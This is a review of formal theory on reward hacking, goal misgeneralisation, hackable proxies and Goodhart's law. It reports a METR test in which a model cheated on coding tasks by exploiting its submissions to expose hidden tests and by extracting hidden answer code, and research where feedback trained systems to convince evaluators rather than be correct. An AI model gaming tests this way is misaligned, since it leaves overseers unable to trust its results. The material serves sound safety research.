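# Formal explanations of unintended behaviour in AI models, and their limits

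## What counts as unintended behaviour, and the formal tools used to explain it

An AI model's behaviour is unintended when it does well by the measure used to train or test the model but badly by what its designers wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a boat in a racing game that circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track, and an evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of building its own oscillator. Mathematical accounts of such cases come from optimisation, learning theory and decision theory, and most start by distinguishing a true objective from a proxy objective. The true objective is what the designer wants, written as a reward function that usually nobody observes. The proxy objective is the measurable stand-in that training optimises.

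A measurement from June 2026 shows how much the difference can matter. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to estimate the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the test included over 100 coding tasks. METR normally counts an attempt that cheats as a failure, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised the horizon beyond 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks. Excluding them left several of the long tasks with no data and gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400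 hours. METR regards none of these figures as robust.

Cheating, in METR's usage, covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows. In one task the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite; in another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected this more often than in any other public model it had run on the same testing software. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.)

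METR used passing the tests as a proxy for doing the work, and the model found ways to pass without doing it. The numbers don't show where this tendency came from. Training may have rewarded similar exploits, or it may have rewarded only honest solutions and still produced a model that behaves this way when tested. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of a task can change how often this happens. A formal account is meant to distinguish between these possibilities.

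### From an intention to a behaviour

Something can go wrong at each step between a designer's intention and a model's behaviour. The designer states an objective that is supposed to capture the intention. People or programs then give feedback on a finite set of cases, and a learning algorithm uses that feedback to set the model's parameters (the numerical weights of a network). The parameters determine what the model does, including in situations that nobody tested.

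Driving shows how unintended behaviour can start with the training objective. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, point out that nobody knows how to write "drive safely and comfortably" as a formula, so engineers have a network imitate human drivers. Humans roll through stop signs, and a faithful imitator will do the same. Average scores create a subtler problem. Suppose model A predicts human steering on wide, empty roads slightly better than model B but handles rare hazards much worse. Because rare hazards barely affect the average score, A can look better while being far more dangerous.

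Feedback can also reward the wrong thing even when the goal sounds right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making them more correct. Both this and the stop-sign case are specification failures, because the stated objective or the feedback rewards something the designer did not want. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gains proxy reward in a way that serves the true objective poorly.

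Next comes the step from feedback to parameters. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use a standard decomposition from learning theory to argue that a trained model almost never fully satisfies its objective, however well someone chose that objective. Take the model's expected loss on the cases it will really meet, and subtract the loss of the best conceivable model:

excess loss = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

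Approximation error arises because a network of limited size cannot represent every function. Estimation error arises because training uses a finite sample. Optimisation error arises because the algorithm stops short of the best parameters for that sample. Maier and colleagues describe all three terms as zero or greater, but optimisation error can be negative, because a run that stops early can do better on new data than the exact minimiser of the training loss. Engineers sometimes stop early for that reason. Their broader point holds, but excess loss is a weak notion of unintended behaviour, since an image classifier that mislabels the occasional photograph has excess loss even though we would not say it pursues the wrong goal.

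Goal misgeneralisation is a more specific failure in which a model competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, although the training rewards were correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, a second, expert agent visited them in the right order, and the first agent earned reward by following it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent still followed and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe them. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Getting stuck is a failure of capability and does limited damage. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this environment, while the agent that followed the wrong partner scored well below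 zero.

Shah and colleagues' explanation is that two settings of the parameters can do equally well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training finds depends partly on chance, such as the random starting weights, and on inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

Terminology in this area is loose. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists goal misgeneralisation among the "synonymous or closely related" names for reward hacking. Grouping the terms this way blurs a practical difference. Correcting the rewards on the existing training cases fixes a specification failure, but it does not help the sphere-following agent, whose rewards were already correct.

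### The quarrel over "outer" and "inner"

Many researchers divide these failures into outer and inner alignment failures. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the terms in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* for a narrow case, in which a network itself searches over possible actions or plans, guided by an objective represented inside it. They call this objective the mesa-objective and the criterion used in training the base objective. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the programmers' intention and the base objective, and inner alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. In their example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and only a maze with blue doors and other red objects would show which.

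Later writers dropped the requirement of an internal search and applied the terms "outer" and "inner" misalignment to failures in general, where the line between them is much harder to draw. Ngo (2022), in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, starts with a behavioural test for models that misbehave competently in a new environment. If the original reward function gives the misbehaviour high reward there, the failure is outer, and if it gives low reward, the failure is inner. This works for a game with a programmed score. But when the new environment is very different, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the original reward to it, and the verdict depends on which one the analyst picks. Ngo therefore also proposes a causal test, which asks how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. If correcting a few examples would have been enough, the failure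 is outer. Rewards and inductive bias both contribute to every action, so the distinction is a matter of degree under this test.

Others disagree about the role of the training data. The forum essay *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* claims that if the training algorithm optimises successfully, any failure to generalise from training to deployment is an outer alignment failure. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's definition has a similar implication, because it treats a proxy as a loss function together with a data distribution. A cow detector that has only seen cows on grass and misses cows on sand then has a flawed proxy, even if its loss function is perfect. Maier and colleagues instead classify the effects of a finite sample as inner failures. The red-door agent can therefore count as either kind of failure, even among people who agree about what happened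 to it.

*A misalignment taxonomy* lists five kinds of inner misalignment and two kinds of outer misalignment. In the comments, a reader reclassifies one of the inner kinds as outer, and the reply is that any failure to generalise can be redescribed as a failure to specify. *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* suggests stating how responsibility divides between the reward function and the training process before assigning blame, which seems sensible. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* raises a more radical objection, that a loss function can shape a network well without expressing what the designer wants. If that is right, the gap between intention and stated objective is sometimes harmless, and an account that measures only that gap can miss what matters.

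### The vocabulary, with one robot

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. For illustration, this report adds the restriction that the robot's battery lasts either for the attic or for the two rooms downstairs.

The state is everything relevant about the robot's situation, such as where it stands and which rooms are dirty. An action is something the robot can do in that state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Only one decision matters here, whether to go up or down, so the probability of going up to the attic is enough to describe the policy.

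A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. The owner values all rooms equally, so the true reward is 1 per room cleaned. Suppose that the proxy pays 1 for the attic and nothing for the rest. The expected return of a policy is the total reward it collects on average. Visit counts record how often, on average, the policy takes each action in each state, and they link behaviour to return:

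J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

Here π is the policy, R(s, a) the reward for action a in state s, F(s, a) the visit count, and the sum runs over all states and actions. In long tasks, the counts give later visits less weight. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) rescales the counts to add up to one and calls the result the occupancy measure. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the attic and downstairs cleans each room 0.5 times on average, so its true return is 1.5 and its proxy return is 0.5. A policy's regret is the best available policy's true return minus its own. Always going downstairs is the best policy, with a true return of 2, so the coin-tossing robot's regret is 0.5.

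For language models, the proxy often comes from human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output people will prefer. The reward model gives each output a score. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one output is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is its score minus the other output's score. Suppose the robot's judges look mainly at photographs of the attic and prefer the attic run in 73% of comparisons. The fitted scores then differ by about 1, and the reward model reproduces the flawed proxy.

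Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy by trial and error towards a higher score. Developers restrain it with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, the model they started from. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, training maximises

average reward-model score − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. If p is the probability of the attic and the reference policy is the coin toss, the divergence is p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)) nats. The formula has the same form if another AI model or a program that runs unit tests replaces the human judges.

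| Policy | Probability of attic | Proxy return | True return | Regret | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (coin toss) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Optimised, β = 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Optimised, no penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Always downstairs | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.69 |

From the first row to the third, the proxy return doubles while the true return falls by a third. This is overoptimisation, where more proxy reward brings less true reward. With the penalty, the true return falls more slowly, but it still falls. The best and worst policies in the table have exactly the same KL divergence from the reference, because KL divergence does not measure quality.

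With the reward repaired, the robot earns 1 for every dirty room it cleans. If it trains in houses where all three rooms are dirty, the rules "go downstairs" and "go where most of the dirt is" produce identical behaviour and earn the same return. Those houses are in distribution, while a house with a spotless ground floor and a dirty attic is out of distribution, meaning unlike the situations seen in training. A robot that learned "go downstairs" earns 0 in that house, when cleaning the attic would have earned 1. Its regret is 1, the same as under the bad proxy, even though the reward function now has no flaw.

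### What an explanation should deliver

The two robots have equal regret for very different reasons, so we have to identify the failure as well as measure the regret it causes. Only then can we tell that the first robot's owner needs better judges and the second's needs more varied houses.

An explanation should also name the conditions under which the failure appears, so that others can test it by changing them. Shah and colleagues did this with a small grid game in which an agent gathers apples, avoids monsters and can pick up shields that destroy them. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in 200-step games after the monsters had gone, and gathered fewer apples as a result. They proposed that because monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" earn similar rewards in training. If so,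 longer training episodes with monster-free stretches should prevent this. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost identically to agents trained on the full 200. The explanation doesn't predict how far the agents trained on 25 steps would lean towards either goal, and they ended up somewhere between the two.

Laidlaw and colleagues observe that a policy with mediocre true reward is not obviously reward hacking, so a definition needs a threshold below which the true reward counts as bad. It also needs a standard for what makes a reasonable proxy. Training a model on the exact negative of the true reward will produce terrible results, but this isn't reward hacking because the negated reward is not a proxy for the true one.

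Predicting unintended behaviour in advance is the hardest thing to ask of a formal explanation. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can predict the point at which further optimisation starts to do harm, so they want to limit the optimisation of general-purpose systems. Their argument rests on how little anyone knows about the gap between what developers intend and the training objective. It may justify caution, but it can't be used to predict how a particular model will behave.

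Much of the theory has a related limit. Skalse and colleagues ask whether there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders, and they deliberately assume nothing about the path that optimisation takes between policies. The robot has such a pair, because cleaning the attic earns more proxy reward while cleaning downstairs earns more true reward. Yet teaching the robot to clean the attic raises the true return from 0 to 1 if it starts out never leaving its charging dock, and lowers it from 2 to 1 if it already cleans downstairs. A theorem that covers every optimiser can show that harm is possible, but predicting what one trained network will do requires facts about its starting point, data and learning algorithm.

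Without those facts, an evaluator can still say something rigorous about a single network, but only by testing it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua represent an intention as a large population of specific requirements, each with its own loss, data and pass mark, and measure how much worse a finished model does on freshly drawn requirements than on the ones used in training. By their simplest theorem, an evaluator needs 3,506 fresh requirements and about 70,000 examples to estimate that gap to within 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence. The guarantee holds for any model, however it was produced, so it does not explain why the gap exists. It also covers only the population of requirements that somebody wrote down, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua list how to choose that population as an open problem.

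## When a proxy objective can be trusted

The safest proxy would be one for which raising the proxy return can never lower the true return. Skalse and colleagues make this precise by comparing policies two at a time. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of available policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. An inversion is a pair of policies that the two rewards rank in strictly opposite order, so ties don't count. Two rewards are unhackable if they have no inversions. A constant reward ties every policy, so it is unhackable with every other reward but useless, and Skalse and colleagues call it trivial. They call two rewards equivalent if both rank all the available policies in the same order. This leaves the question of whether a proxy can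 be unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward.

A proxy for the household robot's true objective can sometimes be trusted. Without the battery limit, the robot can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen. If each room is worth 1, a proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because cleaning the kitchen can at most make up for skipping one rewarded room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since the bedroom and kitchen together are worth more. Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in value also depends on the values. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning only the kitchen.

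### Why randomised policies break safe proxies

These safe cases depend on the robot choosing among eight fixed plans. For example, suppose a single decision has three actions, a, b and c, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and proxy rewards of 2, 0 and 0. The proxy ties b with c, but it doesn't reverse the true order of any two actions. That changes if the robot can also pick a with probability 0.4 and c otherwise. This policy earns 0.8 on both rewards, while always picking b earns 1 in true reward and 0 in proxy reward, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order. The same happens if the probability of picking a is anywhere strictly between 0 and 0.5.

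Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If a policy set contains an open set, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the policy set must be equivalent. Roughly, an open set contains some policy and every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities.

The proof relies on return being linear in visit counts, so each reward has a fixed direction in the space of visit counts along which return rises fastest. If two rewards have different directions, some step raises one return and lowers the other, and a small enough step stays inside an open set. The only exceptions are rewards with the same direction, which rank all policies identically.

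Considering only good policies doesn't rule out hacking, because the policies within any fixed margin of the best return contain an open set. So do the policies that are nearly deterministic but occasionally explore. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable when treated as a proxy for people's broader values. They recommend using learned rewards to train policies in a controlled setting and validating those policies before deployment.

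### Finite sets, and a condition the theorem needed

For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward always exists. One way to find such a proxy is to change the true reward gradually into its negative and stop when two policies it ranked differently first have equal returns. Two policies' returns must become equal before their order can reverse, so the reward at that point ties policies without reversing the order of any pair, as the proxy (2, 0, 0) does with b and c.

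The original theorem required only that two of the policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this isn't enough. If there are only two policies, a second reward can only rank them the same way (equivalent), reverse them (hackable) or tie them (trivial). The same is true of more policies if all their visit counts lie on one line, because every non-trivial reward then orders them from one end of the line to the other. The corrected theorem therefore requires visit counts that are not collinear. This condition is easy to satisfy, and the original conclusion otherwise stands.

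A designer who can't observe the true reward can't tell which proxy is safe, so knowing that one exists is of limited use. There may also be few safe proxies. Skalse and colleagues worked through an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, where reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 possible strict orderings of those policies. In each of the 12, only one pair of policies can be tied without making the whole reward trivial.

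### Right reward, wrong world model

A planner with the correct reward can still choose badly if it mispredicts the consequences of its actions. Its world model, or transition model, gives the probability of each next state after each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the definition to this case by calling two transition models exploitable if, with the reward held fixed, some pair of policies has strictly opposite rankings under them.

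The impossibility result also holds for transition models. On any policy set that contains an open set, every pair of transition models is exploitable unless one is trivial or the two are equivalent. This needs a new proof, because return is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. The new proof compares gradients, the directions in policy space in which each return rises fastest. If the gradients point in different directions anywhere in the open set, a small step produces an inversion. If they always point the same way, the two models must rank all policies alike. The argument also covers rewards, so the theorem of Skalse and colleagues is a special case.

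Neither theorem strictly applies to language models. A language model's states are all the texts it might have to continue. These far outnumber its weights, so training can't adjust every probability independently, and the policies it can reach contain no open set. But the gradient argument still works for changes to the weights. Unless the gradients of the true and proxy returns point in the same direction, some small change to the weights will raise one return and lower the other.

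The hopeful result for finite sets doesn't carry over to world models. The paper's counterexample has two states and three policies: one always takes the rewarded action, one takes it in only one of the states, and one never takes it. Every possible world model ranks the policies in that order, so no two world models can be unexploitable without being equivalent. No error in the world model can mislead the planner in this example, so the result doesn't indicate a danger. It is an open question whether some simple condition guarantees a useful unexploitable pair in other finite sets.

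Since exact safety is so hard to get, the paper also considers a weaker version that ignores small inversions. An inversion now counts only if the returns differ by more than ε under both world models. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and δ is the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions, meaning the most by which they disagree about the probability of any event after any single action. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor that shrinks the weight of each later step. No inversion larger than ε can occur while the effective horizon is at most

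H(ε, δ) = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon H is 11 steps. Making the world model a hundred times more accurate extends it to 101 steps, only about nine times as far. The bound is tight. Suppose one action keeps an agent in a rewarding state and the other has a probability δ of moving it to a state with no reward that it can never leave. A world model that confuses the two actions produces an inversion larger than ε as soon as the horizon exceeds H.

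Two things limit the formula's practical use. Computing δ requires the true dynamics, which the planner lacks. And because δ is a maximum over all states and actions, one badly predicted state shortens the safe horizon even if no sensible policy ever visits it.

### Does one inversion matter?

Knowing that a huge set of policies contains an inversion reveals little about the policy that training will produce. The proxy (2, 0, 0) is hackable, but any policy that maximises it always picks *a*, which is also the best choice under the true reward. Inversions still occur near the maximum, but they hardly matter. Picking *a* 91% of the time and *c* otherwise earns more proxy reward than picking *a* 90% of the time and *b* otherwise (1.82 against 1.80), but less true reward (1.82 against 1.90). However, every policy with a proxy return of at least 1.8 also has a true return of at least 1.8.

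Skalse and colleagues accept much of this objection. They call their definition "arguably too strict" because it is symmetric. A complicated behaviour with low proxy reward and enormous true reward makes a pair of reward functions hackable, but an agent learning to wash dishes, for example, is very unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change. They worry more about simple behaviours with low proxy reward and high true reward. An agent may find one early in training, which leads its designers to trust the proxy, and then lose true reward as optimisation continues. They also cite experiments with hand-built proxies, where optimisation produced reward hacking in five of nine settings.

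They suggest ignoring inversions below some size, or weighting them by how likely training is to encounter them. The weighting requires a description of the path training takes.

### Correlation under a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues compare policies with a single reference policy instead of comparing all policies with each other. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks what they want over the behaviour they have in mind. They therefore define a correlated proxy as a reward whose correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

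Their traffic simulator illustrates both parts. A few autonomous cars drive among human drivers, and the designer wants short commutes but rewards average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When the researchers optimised speed alone, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely.

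The definition excludes some cases that look like reward hacking. In the earlier example, the robot that chose between the attic and downstairs by tossing a coin lost true return when it optimised for the attic. But under the coin toss, the attic reward has a correlation of −1 with the true reward, so it doesn't count as a proxy. The reference policy also sets the standard, so a poor one makes the standard easy to meet. When a policy falls below the standard, the definition doesn't distinguish slight harm from catastrophic harm. Still, the definition meets the objection, because it concerns the policy that optimisation produces. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses this definition, and proves that the repaired proxy is not hackable in this sense.

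The definition leads to a guarantee. Measure each reward's gain over the reference policy in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure μ has moved from the reference policy's occupancy measure μ_ref:

χ² = Σ (μ(s, a) − μ_ref(s, a))² / μ_ref(s, a)

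The guarantee follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. When both rewards are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for, proxy − r × true, has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². Changing the policy can shift that mean by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), so any proxy gain beyond this amount must come with a gain in the true reward.

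If the reference policy in the three-action example chooses a, b and c with equal probability, the correlation is about 0.87. For the policy that always picks a, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.67 in the original units, and the actual gain is 1. Under the strict definition, this proxy is hackable, but the guarantee correctly shows that maximising it does better than the reference policy.

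Dropping the terms that don't depend on the new policy turns the guarantee into the training objective proxy return − λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. The penalty is therefore stronger when the correlation r is weaker.

The guarantee applies only if the new policy does only things that the reference policy sometimes does. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for every r between 0 and 1 there are environments where the guaranteed gain is never above zero, even though some policy improves both rewards. An optimiser that maximises the guaranteed gain would then keep the reference policy. Finally, r is a single summary of the proxy's errors under the reference policy, so it leaves out how extreme the rarest errors are.

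### Testing the chi-squared penalty

The usual KL penalty compares action probabilities state by state, so it can miss small changes that add up over time. Laidlaw and colleagues show this in a simulator of insulin treatment, where a policy stays close to the reference policy in each decision, giving slightly less insulin to save money, but glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range. They prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can support a guarantee like theirs. For a chatbot that gives a single response, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising occupancy, and only the choice of divergence matters. Chi-squared penalises outputs that the reference policy would rarely produce much more heavily than KL does.

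The researchers compared penalties in five environments, with five training runs for each setting. The table gives each method's median true reward at its best penalty strength, and higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
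| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Policies optimised without a penalty did worse than the reference policy in every test. With the chi-squared penalty, the insulin policy closed about 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. The pandemic policy closed only about 11%, so avoiding reward hacking in that case meant giving up most of the possible improvement. For the language model, the chi-squared penalty's advantage over the KL penalty was smaller than the variation between KL runs. The "true" reward in that test was itself a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that it could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

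### Planning for the worst correlated reward

The penalty still trusts one particular proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and look for the policy whose worst return across that whole set is highest. They solve the inner problem exactly. If P is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the worst-case true gain, also in standard deviations, is

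r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

The main change is that this formula subtracts P². A policy has to move away from the reference policy to earn more proxy reward, and the formula doesn't penalise the part of the move that the proxy gain accounts for.

The three-action example shows what the worst case means. With the mean and spread of the true reward fixed, only two rewards have the required correlation with the proxy (2, 0, 0): the true reward, (2, 1, 0), and the same reward with the values of b and c swapped, (2, 0, 1). The proxy gives b and c the same value, so either could be second best. Both rewards rank a first, so the robust method can recommend a whichever one is correct.

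| Policy | Proxy return | True return | True gain over reference | Gain guaranteed by Laidlaw and colleagues | Gain guaranteed by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances (reference) | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always a | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| a with probability 0.4, otherwise c | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.22 | −0.2 |
| Always b | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1.33 | −1 |

The mixture in the third row earns more proxy reward than the reference policy but less true reward, and neither formula guarantees that it is an improvement. Always picking b does no harm under the true reward, but it would lose 1 if the mirror-image reward were the true one.

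The set of all correlated rewards can include implausible ones, which make the policy too cautious. Liu and colleagues therefore add a version of their method for cases where the designer knows which features matter, such as speed or commute time, but not their weights. This version also identifies the weights under which a given policy would do worst, so the designer can see which part of the reward to fix.

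In tests on the same five kinds of environment, the robust policies had better worst-case returns than policies trained with the chi-squared penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues. This is unsurprising, because the new method optimises worst-case return. On the true reward, Liu and colleagues describe their policies only as competitive. In a more informative test, they used the traffic and pandemic simulators and drew 1,000 possible rewards at each of several correlation levels. The general robust method had the highest average return and the lowest variance across a wide range of levels. When the true reward depended on features missing from training, the general method lost little performance, while the version that relied on known features did worse.

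Both methods depend on how well the reference policy covers the possible behaviour. The correlation places no constraint on rewards for states and actions the reference policy never visits, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily bad. In practice, a second network estimates how much more often the new policy visits each state and action than the reference policy does. Liu and colleagues found that the original implementation trained this network too little, so its policies still visited states and actions the reference policy never does, and that longer training reduced the problem. They exclude trajectories with such visits from their worst-case scores and separately report how much of this behaviour occurs.

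The designer also has to choose r, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to do it. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. Laidlaw and colleagues picked their penalty strengths by looking at the true reward, which a designer can't do in a real application. Measuring r directly would require true rewards for at least a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, and even an accurate value would describe only that behaviour.

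## What stronger optimisation does to an imperfect proxy

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A proxy can therefore track the true objective well over ordinary behaviour but stop tracking it once training pushes the proxy reward high.

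*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can fail to serve the goal. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the true value plus some error, so selecting for high scores also selects for large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. In extremal Goodhart, high scores come from unusual conditions where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can measure. In causal Goodhart, intervening on the proxy breaks its link with the goal. For example, a teacher who changes students' grades doesn't teach them anything by doing so. Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. In the standard story, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred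 cobras to collect the money.

A reward model may learn that long answers are good because informative answers tend to be long. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives this as an example of causal Goodhart, since training on that reward makes answers longer but no better. According to the paper, the effect should look much like regressional Goodhart in measurements.

### Light and heavy tails

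Regressional Goodhart is the easiest to analyse. Suppose every possible output has a true value G, its score under the true objective, and a proxy score M = G + error. If G and the error are independent and both standard normal (mean 0, variance 1), an output with proxy score u has an expected true value of u/2, because G and the error have the same distribution and add up to u, so each contributes half on average. An output that scores 10 has an expected true value of 5, and one that scores 8 has an expected true value of 4, so selecting harder still improves the expected result.

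This changes if the error has a heavy tail. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t ≥ 1, while G stays standard normal.

| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

An error above 100 occurs once in 10,000 outputs, but a normally distributed true value essentially never comes near 100. A score of 100 therefore almost always comes from an ordinary output with a huge error, and the expected true value returns to 0, the average without selection.

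*Embedded Agency* recommends Bayesian reasoning against regressional Goodhart. Here, that means replacing each score with the expected true value given that score. With normal errors, this halves every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. With the heavy-tailed error, it ranks a score of 4 above a score of 100, so a designer who knew the distributions of both the true value and the error would aim for a score near 4, but designers rarely know them.

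El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the correlation between the proxy M and the true value G among the outputs with the highest proxy scores. They call it weak Goodhart if this correlation approaches zero, which makes further selection useless, and strong Goodhart if it becomes negative, which makes further selection harmful. Normally distributed errors produce only a very weak version of the effect, because the correlation shrinks extremely slowly and the true value keeps rising.

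Suppose the true value G is uniform between 0 and 1. If the proxy's error is exponentially distributed with mean 0.1, the expected true value levels off at about 0.90 once the selection threshold passes 1. With a power-law error, whose tail shrinks as a power of the error's size, the expected true value rises at first as the threshold increases, but then falls back to 0.5, the average without selection.

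The drop happens because large power-law errors tend to exceed the minimum needed by a lot. Take an error whose probability density shrinks like 1/x⁴, so that errors above x average 1.5x, and keep only outputs that score at least 11. An output with a true value of 1 needs an error of at least 10, which averages 15, for a total score of 16. An output with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 11, which averages 16.5, so the worse output has the higher expected score.

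El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the true value G also follows a power law, and its tail is heavier than the error's, the correlation between the proxy and G among top scorers approaches 1. Stronger selection then makes the proxy more reliable.

One suggested rough limit on selection when errors are heavy-tailed is to keep at least a fraction √(1/r² − 1) of the candidates, where r is the overall correlation. A correlation of 0.99 would justify keeping only the top 14%, and safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The limit can be far too cautious. In one example, it would have stopped selection at about 1 candidate in 256, but the harm began only at about 1 in 4 million.

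### When the error depends on the true value

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop this assumption in two cases. In the first, G and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among outputs that score above a high threshold m, the average true value is then about

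m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With equal variances and no covariance, this is m/2, as in the earlier example. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which guarantees that the coefficient is positive. Without that condition it can be negative; for example, a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 give −0.25. But such a proxy is negatively correlated with the true value, so nobody would have reason to choose it. Under joint normality, the expected true value is a linear function of the proxy score, so if raising the score increases the expected true value at first, it continues to do so.

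Their heavy-tailed case is much worse. The true value follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error again exceeds t with probability 1/t², but large errors now tend to come with low true values. Above a threshold of 100, the average true value is about 0.0001. With a lighter error tail of 1/t³, it falls further, to about 0.000001, because in this construction an equally large error then requires an even lower true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi call cases like this, where the true value falls to its minimum, "strong", and cases where it returns to the unselected average "weak".

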